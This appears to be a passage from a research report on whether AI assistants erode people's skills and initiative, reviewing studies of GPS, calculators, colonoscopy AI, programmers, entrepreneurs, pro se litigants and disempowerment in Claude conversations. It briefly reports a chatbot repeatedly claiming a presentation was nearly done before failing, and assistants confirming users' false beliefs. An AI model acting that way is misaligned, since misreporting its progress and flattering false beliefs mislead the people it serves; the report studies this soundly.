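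Drivers with more GPS experience did somewhat worse on the first test with new combinations (r = −0.22). They also noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26) and drew poorer maps of one maze (r = −0.22). These relationships are weak, since GPS experience accounts for only 5% to 7% of the differences between drivers on each measure (r²). Most of the other correlations in the study were not significant.

Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on one maze test (r = −0.68). With so few people, the confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or very weak.

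Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than others did. If poor navigators were simply using GPS more, one might expect heavy users to rate themselves lower. But these ratings were a bad guide to performance. People who thought they had a good sense of direction did slightly worse on the tests with new combinations (r = −0.25). Heavy users could therefore have been worse navigators from the start without knowing it.

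*How is GPS used?* cites other studies in which people who depended more on GPS were more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore. If depending on GPS makes people explore less, it would reduce their initiative as well as their skill. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who dislike getting lost have good reason to use GPS.

### Calculators in school

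Research on calculators counts against the fear that relying on a tool erodes skill. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis combined 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics. When pupils used them in both lessons and tests, their calculation and problem-solving improved. When tests did not allow them, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had held back pupils' skills. Pupils who used them also liked mathematics more. The US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics reached much the same conclusion in *Calculator Use*, its summary of nearly 200 studies.

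These averages combine pupils who already knew some arithmetic with pupils who were just learning it. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment that separated the two groups. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third graders, aged about eight or nine, practise multiplication for one class period. Some worked out the answers themselves and others read them off a calculator, and all of them used a calculator to check. On a later test without calculators, children who had known few multiplication facts did worse if they had practised by reading the answers off a calculator. The practice method made no difference for children who already knew some of the facts.

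A 1986 review by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart also found that calculators generally did no harm, except in the fourth grade, where regular use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. According to The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up*, the official US mathematics panel of 2008 warned that children's arithmetic would suffer to the degree that calculators kept it from becoming automatic.

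So a calculator seems fairly safe once a child has learned the basics, which schools have usually taught first. It also leaves the pupil to work out what to calculate. In the water tank problem, a calculator could subtract a half from two thirds, but Nora would have to realise that she needed to subtract. A chatbot can read the problem and solve the whole thing. That may be why students in Turkey did worse on an exam after practising with plain GPT-4, although calculators had done little damage to earlier generations.

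### Endoscopists before and after AI

Some of the first evidence on experts who use AI at work comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare unaided examinations before and after the doctors had become used to it. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years of experience.

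In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the difference.

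It would be surprising if specialists with decades of practice lost a fifth of their detection rate within three months. The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same winter, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions the season and the mix of patients as possible explanations. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the average number found per examination hardly changed.

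ICT&Health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A similar gain over the earlier unaided rate of 28.4% would have given about 36%. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI running, or that winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas would also explain some of the fall in unaided detection.

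A longer Norwegian trial has since tested the same worry. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the team took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

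| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians showed no significant loss. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a small loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

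The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their final rate of 36.3% was higher than at the start, but mostly because of who did the examinations. Three of the doctors with lower rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase. After the team allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). That is not entirely reassuring, because trainees might have been expected to improve with well over a year of extra practice. But the study had no trainees who worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether AI limited their improvement.

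Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it, and concluded that training with AI had improved their later independent work. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

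The evidence that AI erodes experts' detection skills is weaker in 2026 than it looked in 2025. AI that marks spots on a screen also still leaves the doctor to steer the instrument, examine the bowel and decide what to remove, so an assistant that did more of the work might have a larger effect.

### Programmers learning something new

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied a task much closer to Emil's in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete short tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The research came from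 Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. People scored below 40% on average if they had it write everything, handed over more and more of the work, or kept asking it to fix their errors. Others averaged 65% or more, about as well as the people without AI. Some of them asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. The rest had the assistant write code, but either asked for an explanation along with it or questioned the assistant afterward until they understood the result.

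These professional programmers differed in nearly the same way as Emil and Nora. But only a few people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers in the fraction experiments. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. The study's main comparison was randomised, though, and its result resembles those of the student trials in which AI gave ready answers.

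Not all workers learn less with AI. As Contractor and Reyes note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that customer-support agents learned from an assistant that suggested replies. During outages, agents who had been using it still handled customers faster than they had before they got it. They saw examples of good replies all day and had to decide whether to send them. They were also learning to do more or less what the assistant did, whereas a programmer who lets AI write code may never look at how the code works.

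### Operators who wanted the controls back

People can lose either skill or initiative without losing the other. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual, so those operators had not become passive. Bainbridge thought people valued skill partly for its status and partly because it assured them they could cope if they had to take over. Without that skill, they had a very boring job that still carried a lot of responsibility.

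Bainbridge cites a preliminary 1979 study which found that operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they could control the process well and had varied work. Good control was linked to this feeling whether it was manual or came through adequate automation. Nora might feel much the same about a game that she directs and an assistant mostly writes.

In a larger and more recent study, *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2024), Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev compared workers across 20 European countries in industries that had adopted robots at different speeds. Workers in industries that adopted more robots found their work less meaningful and had less autonomy, such as freedom to decide the order and pace of their tasks, but they did not feel less competent. The loss of autonomy was concentrated among people with repetitive, monotonous jobs, and working with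 computers seemed to protect against it.

An industrial robot often sets the pace for the people beside it. A chatbot user usually sets her own pace and can ignore the answer, so in this respect a chatbot is more like the computers than the robots. That could change if her employer used AI to decide what she does next and how long she may take. The study also measured autonomy only at work, and someone with a dull job may still take initiative outside it, for example by starting a choir.

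### Free time in Marienthal

The best-known study of a community that suddenly had a lot of free time found that people became less active, whereas optimists sometimes expect people to take up ambitious projects of their own once machines do more of the work. The community was Marienthal, a village near Vienna that depended on a textile factory, which closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village soon afterwards and published *Marienthal* in 1933. In about three quarters of the village's 478 families, nobody had a regular job.

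People had far more time to read, and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Political activity also declined. Men walked slowly along the main street, stopped often, and later had trouble saying how they had spent the day. Women kept busier because they still had households to run.

The children seem to have lowered their hopes too. The researchers asked schoolchildren in Marienthal and nearby villages what they wanted for Christmas. The Marienthal children's wishes would have cost about 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 in the other villages. Many of the Marienthal children added that they would want these things if their parents had the money.

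Marienthal is a poor guide to a future in which AI does the work and people remain comfortable, because the villagers lost their income along with their jobs. Many lived on little more than bread, potatoes and coffee. The researchers found that families' attitudes varied with money. The families they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult, while the apathetic families had 19. The benefit rules also discouraged initiative, because people could lose their payments for taking small jobs.

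Poverty probably doesn't explain everything, because library books were free and a hungry man can still read, although he may find it hard to concentrate. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people more than wages, including a timetable, contact with others and a part in some shared purpose. To separate the loss of these things from poverty, researchers would need to study people who lost their work but kept their income. Pensioners come close, but most expected to stop working and had years to prepare.

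Marienthal gives optimists reason to doubt that free time alone produces ambition. Nora's plans for a two-player game grew out of something she was already doing. A villager who lost his job after twenty years at a loom had no such project to turn to, and nobody around him was starting one either.

### Choosing the destination

The older tools are a useful guide to what happens when people stop practising. The pilots' difficulties suggest that planning and diagnosis deserve more concern than routine manual skills, and the calculator studies suggest that it helps to learn the basics first. But nobody checks whether Emil can still find a bug, whereas American rules don't let pilots fly on instruments after six months without practice, and airlines retrain their crews regularly.

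Unlike an autopilot, an AI assistant can also teach its user. If Emil wanted to learn to program, he could ask it for exercises, have it explain his mistakes and tell it not to write the code. A satnav gives a driver who wants to learn the way across Montreal little such help beyond a map. Comparisons with older tools may therefore make AI look worse for skills than it has to be.

Earlier automation may also make AI look safer for initiative than it is. Each of the older tools took over part of a task after someone had chosen the goal. The driver enters a destination, the pupil decides which numbers to multiply, and the airline tells the pilot where to fly. Emil can ask an assistant which game to make, whether to make one at all, and what to do with his life instead. If choosing goals takes practice, as navigating does, relying on the assistant could leave him without that practice for years.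 The studies of pilots and drivers could not have detected such a loss, because the participants' destinations were already set.

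## Whether people attempt more when they have AI

Optimists care most about what people will try to do, which tests of unaided skill don't measure. Researchers have plenty of evidence about what adults feel AI lets them do, less about what they start, and very little about whether they continue with it.

### Daily users who feel more capable

The daily chatbot users interviewed by Beacock and colleagues reported gains in five kinds of agency, ranging from small repairs to dealings with hospitals.

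| Kind of agency | One person's example |
|---|---|
| Instrumental (tasks) | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT recognised the part he couldn't name |
| Cognitive (thinking) | Lazar organised his thoughts about philosophy |
| Affective (feelings) | Angela calmed down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational (other people) | Teddy compared his personality profile with an interviewer's |
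| Structural (institutions) | Koh learned enough about autism to assess the experts treating his son |

Angela, an American, reported some of the largest gains. She had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called the chatbot her adviser, nutritionist and big sister, and asked it questions she used to ask her best friend. She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with good friends and plenty of interests, thought of AI strictly as a tool and used it for paperwork, lesson planning and proofreading.

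Throughout the study, people with unstable lives used AI for more things and felt they had gained more, while people with stable lives mostly felt they got tasks done more efficiently. AI may help most where other support is missing, but someone interviewed after a terrible year may also feel more capable simply because the year is over.

Few of the gains involved a bigger goal. One of the clearer exceptions is Lotte, a German flight attendant in her mid-forties who became a DJ after AI helped her make music she lacked the skills to make alone. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, spent the time she saved on two-hour lunches with colleagues, which may well be a good use of the time but isn't a more ambitious goal.

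Mistakes rarely stop people from using AI. A chatbot promised to build an investor presentation for Rhonda, an American business owner, and repeatedly told her it was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

Many users also worried about what they were losing. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, was about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum when he told himself to do it in his head. Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT, got stuck, and then berated herself for wasting time. She had doubted herself long before AI, and now she assumed that anything ChatGPT wrote was better than what she could write.

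The study can't show whether AI caused any of the achievements. It had no comparison group, and nearly all the evidence comes from users' own accounts, although the team also interviewed a friend or relative of each of four participants per country. Google paid for the work.

### What 80,000 Claude users hoped for

The interviews that Clark mentioned at Oxford cover far more people in much less depth. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries in December 2025. It asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and sorted each answer into one category. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted to do better work. Another 13.7% wanted personal transformation, such as better health or self-understanding, and 8.4% wanted to learn.

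When Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes, though a single step is a low bar. The step was learning something for 9.9% of people, building something previously out of their reach for 8.7%, and emotional support for 6.1%. These categories don't match the list of hopes, so they don't show how many of the people who wanted to transform themselves felt they had.

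People also feared losing ability. Becoming mentally passive or losing skills worried 16.3%, and nearly half of those who raised this said they had already seen it happen. More people, 21.9%, had the broader worry of losing autonomy, for example because AI would make decisions for them. Among people in skilled trades, 45% had experienced benefits for learning. Only 4% of them had seen mental decline, compared with 24% of teachers. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, which fits the school studies. But teachers also have more chances to notice a decline, because their work involves watching other people think.

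Some of the stories describe larger goals. A French software engineer recalled spending three years on a game before AI and having to scale down the plan. A Chilean who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years, and had touched a computer only two or three times, started a business with AI. A Ukrainian learned two programming languages with Claude's help and got a junior job at an IT company, which also brought a deferment from military service. That last change widened the person's options, and an outsider could verify it.

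But the report doesn't include figures on how many people changed careers, or how many tried and failed. The interviewees were active Claude users who had volunteered to talk to Claude about AI. The interview covered their hopes before their worries, and someone who describes a dream to a friendly interviewer may not be acting on it.

### New tasks and faster ones

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to distinguish doing new things from doing old things faster. Among people who explicitly mentioned an effect on their productivity, 48% said they could do new kinds of task, and 40% said they could work faster. For example, a landscaper was building a music application, and an accountant had cut a two-hour job to 15 minutes.

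This somewhat supports the optimists, because people who only got faster would not have mentioned new abilities. However, Claude inferred these categories from what people happened to mention, and a landscaper's first app is more interesting to talk about than faster invoicing. The interviews also don't show whether the landscaper finished the app.

Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its own engineers and researchers about this more directly in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This figure is imprecise because people answered Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* by choosing from bands 20 percentage points wide, so 1% and 19% counted as the same answer. Their answers may also be biased, since they gave them under their own names to a company that sells Claude.

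The extra work included interactive data charts, documentation, tests, experiments, and small repairs that people had put off for years. Much of it had gone undone because doing it by hand wasn't worth the time. If a chart is worth half an hour of an engineer's time but takes four hours to make, it makes sense for her to skip it. When the chart takes only ten minutes, she does something new by making it, but her ambitions haven't grown.

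Other staff described aiming higher. Engineers who had avoided databases or interface design began working on them, and a senior engineer thought that juniors were choosing bolder projects. One person said that Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have abandoned at once. In the fraction experiments, people skipped more problems after losing their assistant, but the same person could attempt more with AI and also give up more often after losing it.

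These employees were already skilled and had colleagues who could catch mistakes. Their employer also chose most of their larger goals and received much of the benefit.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Kenya that measured changes in people's income, which interviews can't do reliably. The trial recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen half could ask an adviser based on GPT-4 questions through WhatsApp, and the other half got business training guides, which owners hardly ever use.

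Over the next two months, access to the adviser made no detectable difference to revenues and profits on average. However, according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing better may have gained over 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss. In the 2024 version, the estimated gain for stronger businesses was 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.38, which includes zero.

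Weaker and stronger business owners asked the AI adviser similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they used different suggestions. Weaker owners were more likely than similar owners without the adviser to mention advertising or cutting prices. Stronger owners made changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

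A price cut can easily hurt a shop's profits. Suppose a shopkeeper buys bottles of soda for 40 shillings each and sells 100 a day at 50, for a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. If she lowers the price to 45, she makes only 5 shillings a bottle and has to sell 200 a day to earn the same. "Lower your prices to attract customers" is plausible advice, and she needs to know her own customers to see that it's wrong for her.

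David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that adding human coaches might help those who lack it. His explanation fits Clark's experience with his newsletter, but it is less certain than the difference in income, because the team inferred it afterwards from what owners wrote about their businesses. The AI adviser also ran on a 2023 model, and an adviser with a better model might have asked about the soda before recommending a discount.

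The trial provides less evidence about ambition. About a fifth of the questions concerned new business ideas, often for a different kind of business than the owner already had. These questions show some interest in doing more, but the researchers measured sales and profits, not whether anyone opened a second business or was still running it a year later.

### More launches, few updates

More people seem to be starting businesses. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared small geographic areas before and after the release of ChatGPT. Areas that already had a lot of AI activity gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large ones started. But areas with many AI specialists may have been about to see a surge in new firms anyway, and a count of new firms doesn't show how many lasted.

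In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new software and other digital products. They could also follow projects after they started. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, launches by people working alone had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. The share of solo launches rose most in fields where teams had been common, such as financial technology. This suggests that people were taking on projects that would once have required a partner.

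The share of solo products with no update on the site within a year was already 95.1% before ChatGPT, and it rose to 97% afterward. Not all of these products were necessarily abandoned, since some owners may have kept improving them without announcing it there.

The total number of continued projects may even have risen. If solo launches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, for example, the number with an update would rise from 49 at the old rate to 60 at the new one. If Emil launches three games and drops them all, he has tried more than he would have without AI, but he would be more ambitious in the sense used here only if he kept pursuing one of them.

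Teams gained on solo founders among the ten highest-ranked products each day, with their share rising from 50% to 53%. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI has made starting easier and that the hard part is now developing a product and coordinating the work. They could not tell who had used AI, though, and other changes in the technology industry after 2022 could have led more people to launch something alone.

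People who can't program are also building software they need by describing it to an AI, which programmers call vibe coding. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a teacher of children aged 6 to 11 who made an app in Romanian for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, tested the result and had its many mistakes corrected until the app worked. This was a new goal, but she was also an enthusiast who had completed an online course, and she is one of the study's authors. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports early promise among medical staff with little or no coding experience, with important caveats.

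AI may also help people plan a business. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who had practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on a final business plan, compared with 60.5% for 16 students who had not. With so few students, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). A better plan is useful, but most of the work of running a business comes after it.

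### More lawsuits, but little sign of more success

American court records are unusual in showing both what people attempted and how it turned out. Suing someone without a lawyer takes initiative, and the hardest part used to be writing the complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. The share brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards, and the average number they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found almost the same rise in a larger set of cases. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents.

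Cohen-Sasson then looked for complaints that read as if AI had helped write them, judging by their even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and use of words that chatbots favour. The table compares these with other complaints that people without lawyers wrote in their own format after ChatGPT's release. It covers civil rights cases and a broad group of cases under other federal laws.

| | Reads like AI | Other complaints |
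|---|---|---|
| Person's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance. Still, the complaints that looked more professional did no better, and courts dismissed more of them. This could happen without AI harming anyone's case. If AI makes a complaint easy to write, people with hopeless cases who would once have given up will file too, and the average case will get weaker.

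People without lawyers did file more cases, and many of them seem to have been newcomers. Some may value having a court consider their complaint even if they lose. If the share of cases that succeed stays the same, more cases also means more people win. But Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is still very rare for someone without a lawyer to win. The increase doesn't seem to come mainly from the poorest people, since the share of people without lawyers who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

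### When feeling able and being able come apart

AI let Angela, the Kenyan shopkeepers and the people filing lawsuits do things they had not done before. Whether they gained more income, options or influence also depended on other things.

The advantage a person gets from AI depends partly on what everyone else can do. Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, told Beacock and colleagues that AI had improved her emails and her preparation for meetings, and that senior men now took her more seriously. She credited AI with her higher pay. She may be right, but some of her advantage came from writing better than people expected of someone in her position. As her colleagues begin to use AI too, she could lose that advantage even if she keeps her skill and confidence.

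Employers or clients may also take the gain from higher productivity. Suppose a freelance translator finishes two documents a day instead of one, and her clients, who know about AI, now pay half as much for each. She may feel twice as capable, but she earns the same. Of the people in Anthropic's interviews who mentioned who benefited from their higher productivity, 10% described employers or clients asking for and getting more work. Among people early in their careers, only 60% said they benefited themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. If that pattern lasts, early-career workers could become more productive without gaining much freedom to choose what they do next.

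People can also misjudge how much they gain from AI. Anthropic cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped up their work on code they knew well. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but people who feel faster still have to time their work to know whether they are.

The daily users generally did not feel that AI gave them more say over the job market, government or technology, even when they felt far more capable in their own lives. Elsa, a German actor and writer, felt powerless about what AI would do to society. This is to be expected if the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, but people also had little say over such things before chatbots.

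People can also benefit from AI without feeling more agency. Isaac, a young man in Singapore's semiconductor industry, often used AI to look things up but felt no increase in agency, because he had been raised to believe he could shape his life. A questionnaire would record no gain for him even if AI saved him five hours a week. It might record a huge gain for Angela because she found the nerve to do something she could already do. Finding that nerve could still change her life, since people who don't believe they can leave a job or a partner often stay.

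All of this evidence comes from adults or older students, most of whom formed their ambitions before they had AI. Simo's nine-year-old daughter built a website in a weekend, but nobody has measured how many children do such things, or what they try next. Researchers could give an AI assistant to half of several hundred twelve-year-olds, chosen at random. A year later, they could ask the children in both groups what they were working on and to show it.

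## Whether AI products reward independence or dependence

Emil's assistant did exactly what he asked, and he would have given every repair a thumbs up. Nora would have rated her explanations just as highly, so the company couldn't have seen from the ratings that only one of them was learning to program. If the effect of AI depends on how it helps, it matters whether companies have a reason to care about that difference.

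How much a company gains from dependence varies with how it charges. A company that relies on advertising earns more the longer people use its assistant. One that charges by the amount of use earns more when Emil hands over a bug than when he fixes it himself. With a flat monthly subscription, heavy use costs the company money, and it profits when people renew. Emil has a strong reason to renew because he can't continue without the assistant. But Nora may renew too because her projects keep growing, and a school may cancel a tutoring program if exam results don't improve. Companies can therefore make money from independence if whoever pays can see it, though parents can see a finished game more easily than a child's ability to repair one.

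### Training on approval

The usual way of training assistants may also favour dependence, even if nobody at the company wants it. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the choices. Finally, they train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. In a common version, the scores follow this rule:

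P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose people compare two replies to one of Emil's error messages. Reply A gives the repaired code, and reply B asks what he changed just before the game broke. If 80% choose A, the preference model learns to score A about 1.4 points higher, without accounting for what Emil will be able to do in March. The assistant then learns to send repaired code.

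Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers assume too readily that what people prefer now will also benefit them later. They call this problem "alignment myopia". They list greater confidence and perceived autonomy among the immediate benefits of AI, and loss of self-trust and agency among the long-term risks. An assistant could therefore get good ratings for raising people's perceived agency while lowering their actual agency. The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test this directly. They also don't think training is the only cause.

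In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of such a conflict. They retrained several models to answer personal questions with information, options or questions of their own instead of a verdict. They asked 200 online workers to compare the retrained models' replies with the original, more direct ones. The workers preferred the direct replies, and an automatic quality score also favoured directness. But when asked which replies would help them develop their own interpretation, the workers preferred those of the retrained models.

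The 200 people guessed which replies would help, and nobody checked whether they were right. Wanting a verdict can also be sensible, since someone who asks how to spend a free evening may not want to learn how to make decisions.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

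1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. their value judgements are not true to their own values, or
3. their actions don't fit those values.

In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her view of reality. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when those aren't her real priorities. Or she could ask it to write her public comment and then send what it wrote, even though it misstates her position.

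A language model rated each conversation for the potential for these three kinds of harm.

| Kind | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms false beliefs or makes things up | It agrees that the government is plotting against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgements | The user trusts nobody else's ethical guidance |
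| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions and actions that involve their values | The user does this in many parts of life |

Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than actual harm because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. A woman who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may send what she would have written herself, or something she regrets for years. The researchers compare this situation to seeing a doctor, who has a lot of power over a patient's treatment but may use it as the patient would wish.

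They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

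Conversations about personal subjects were riskier. When the team included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the action cases, people often asked the AI what to say and accepted a complete script. Some of the most dependent users asked for guidance before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

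The ratings are fairly rough. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one step of each other, but the scale has only four steps. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone became dependent over time.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on her values. By this definition, Emil may not be disempowered, since he wanted a working game and got one. The study therefore can't show how common his kind of dependence is. It is more useful for understanding whether people's goals and judgements remain their own, the part of agency that studies of pilots and fraction problems don't measure.

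### Rising rates and high ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025. People were discussing risky subjects more, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Or, as Claude made fewer plain mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate technical conversations, so personal ones made up a larger share of the set. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

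People gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average for all three kinds of potential harm, including when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when people had acted against their values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. So ratings seem to reflect only the harm that people notice. Emil would not have noticed his, at least until his subscription ended.

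This doesn't prove that people liked the disempowering parts, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random. On these prompts, the preference model did not push the assistant towards disempowerment, but it did little to discourage it. Companies now also train assistants on written principles, which could discourage disempowering replies where ratings don't.

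### Motives and problematic use

A few studies have followed the same people over time. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults in August 2024 and again a year later. They measured problematic use, which is use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. This differs from dependence as this report defines it. Emil has no trouble closing his laptop, and someone who can't stop chatting with AI at night may still do excellent work without it.

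The first survey covered four motives for using AI: escaping problems, company, entertainment, and practical aims such as learning. Each predicted more problematic use a year later. People with any escape motive scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than people with none, and the difference was similar for company. How often people used AI explained a fairly small part of these links. Using it to manage feelings or get through difficulties explained much more, even for people who had started with practical aims.

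This suggests that emotional use is a warning sign, but the evidence is limited. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale. The second survey measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so either could have led to the other. The original version of the scale also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and this overlap with the emotional-use questions may explain part of the link.

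The same people had earlier taken part in an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. The researchers assigned some of them to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while the others carried on as usual. Those assigned to the chatbot became more attached to it but did not report more dependence. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. This is mildly reassuring, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Following a researcher's instructions to use a chatbot for ten minutes a day is also very different from choosing to use one for three hours a night.

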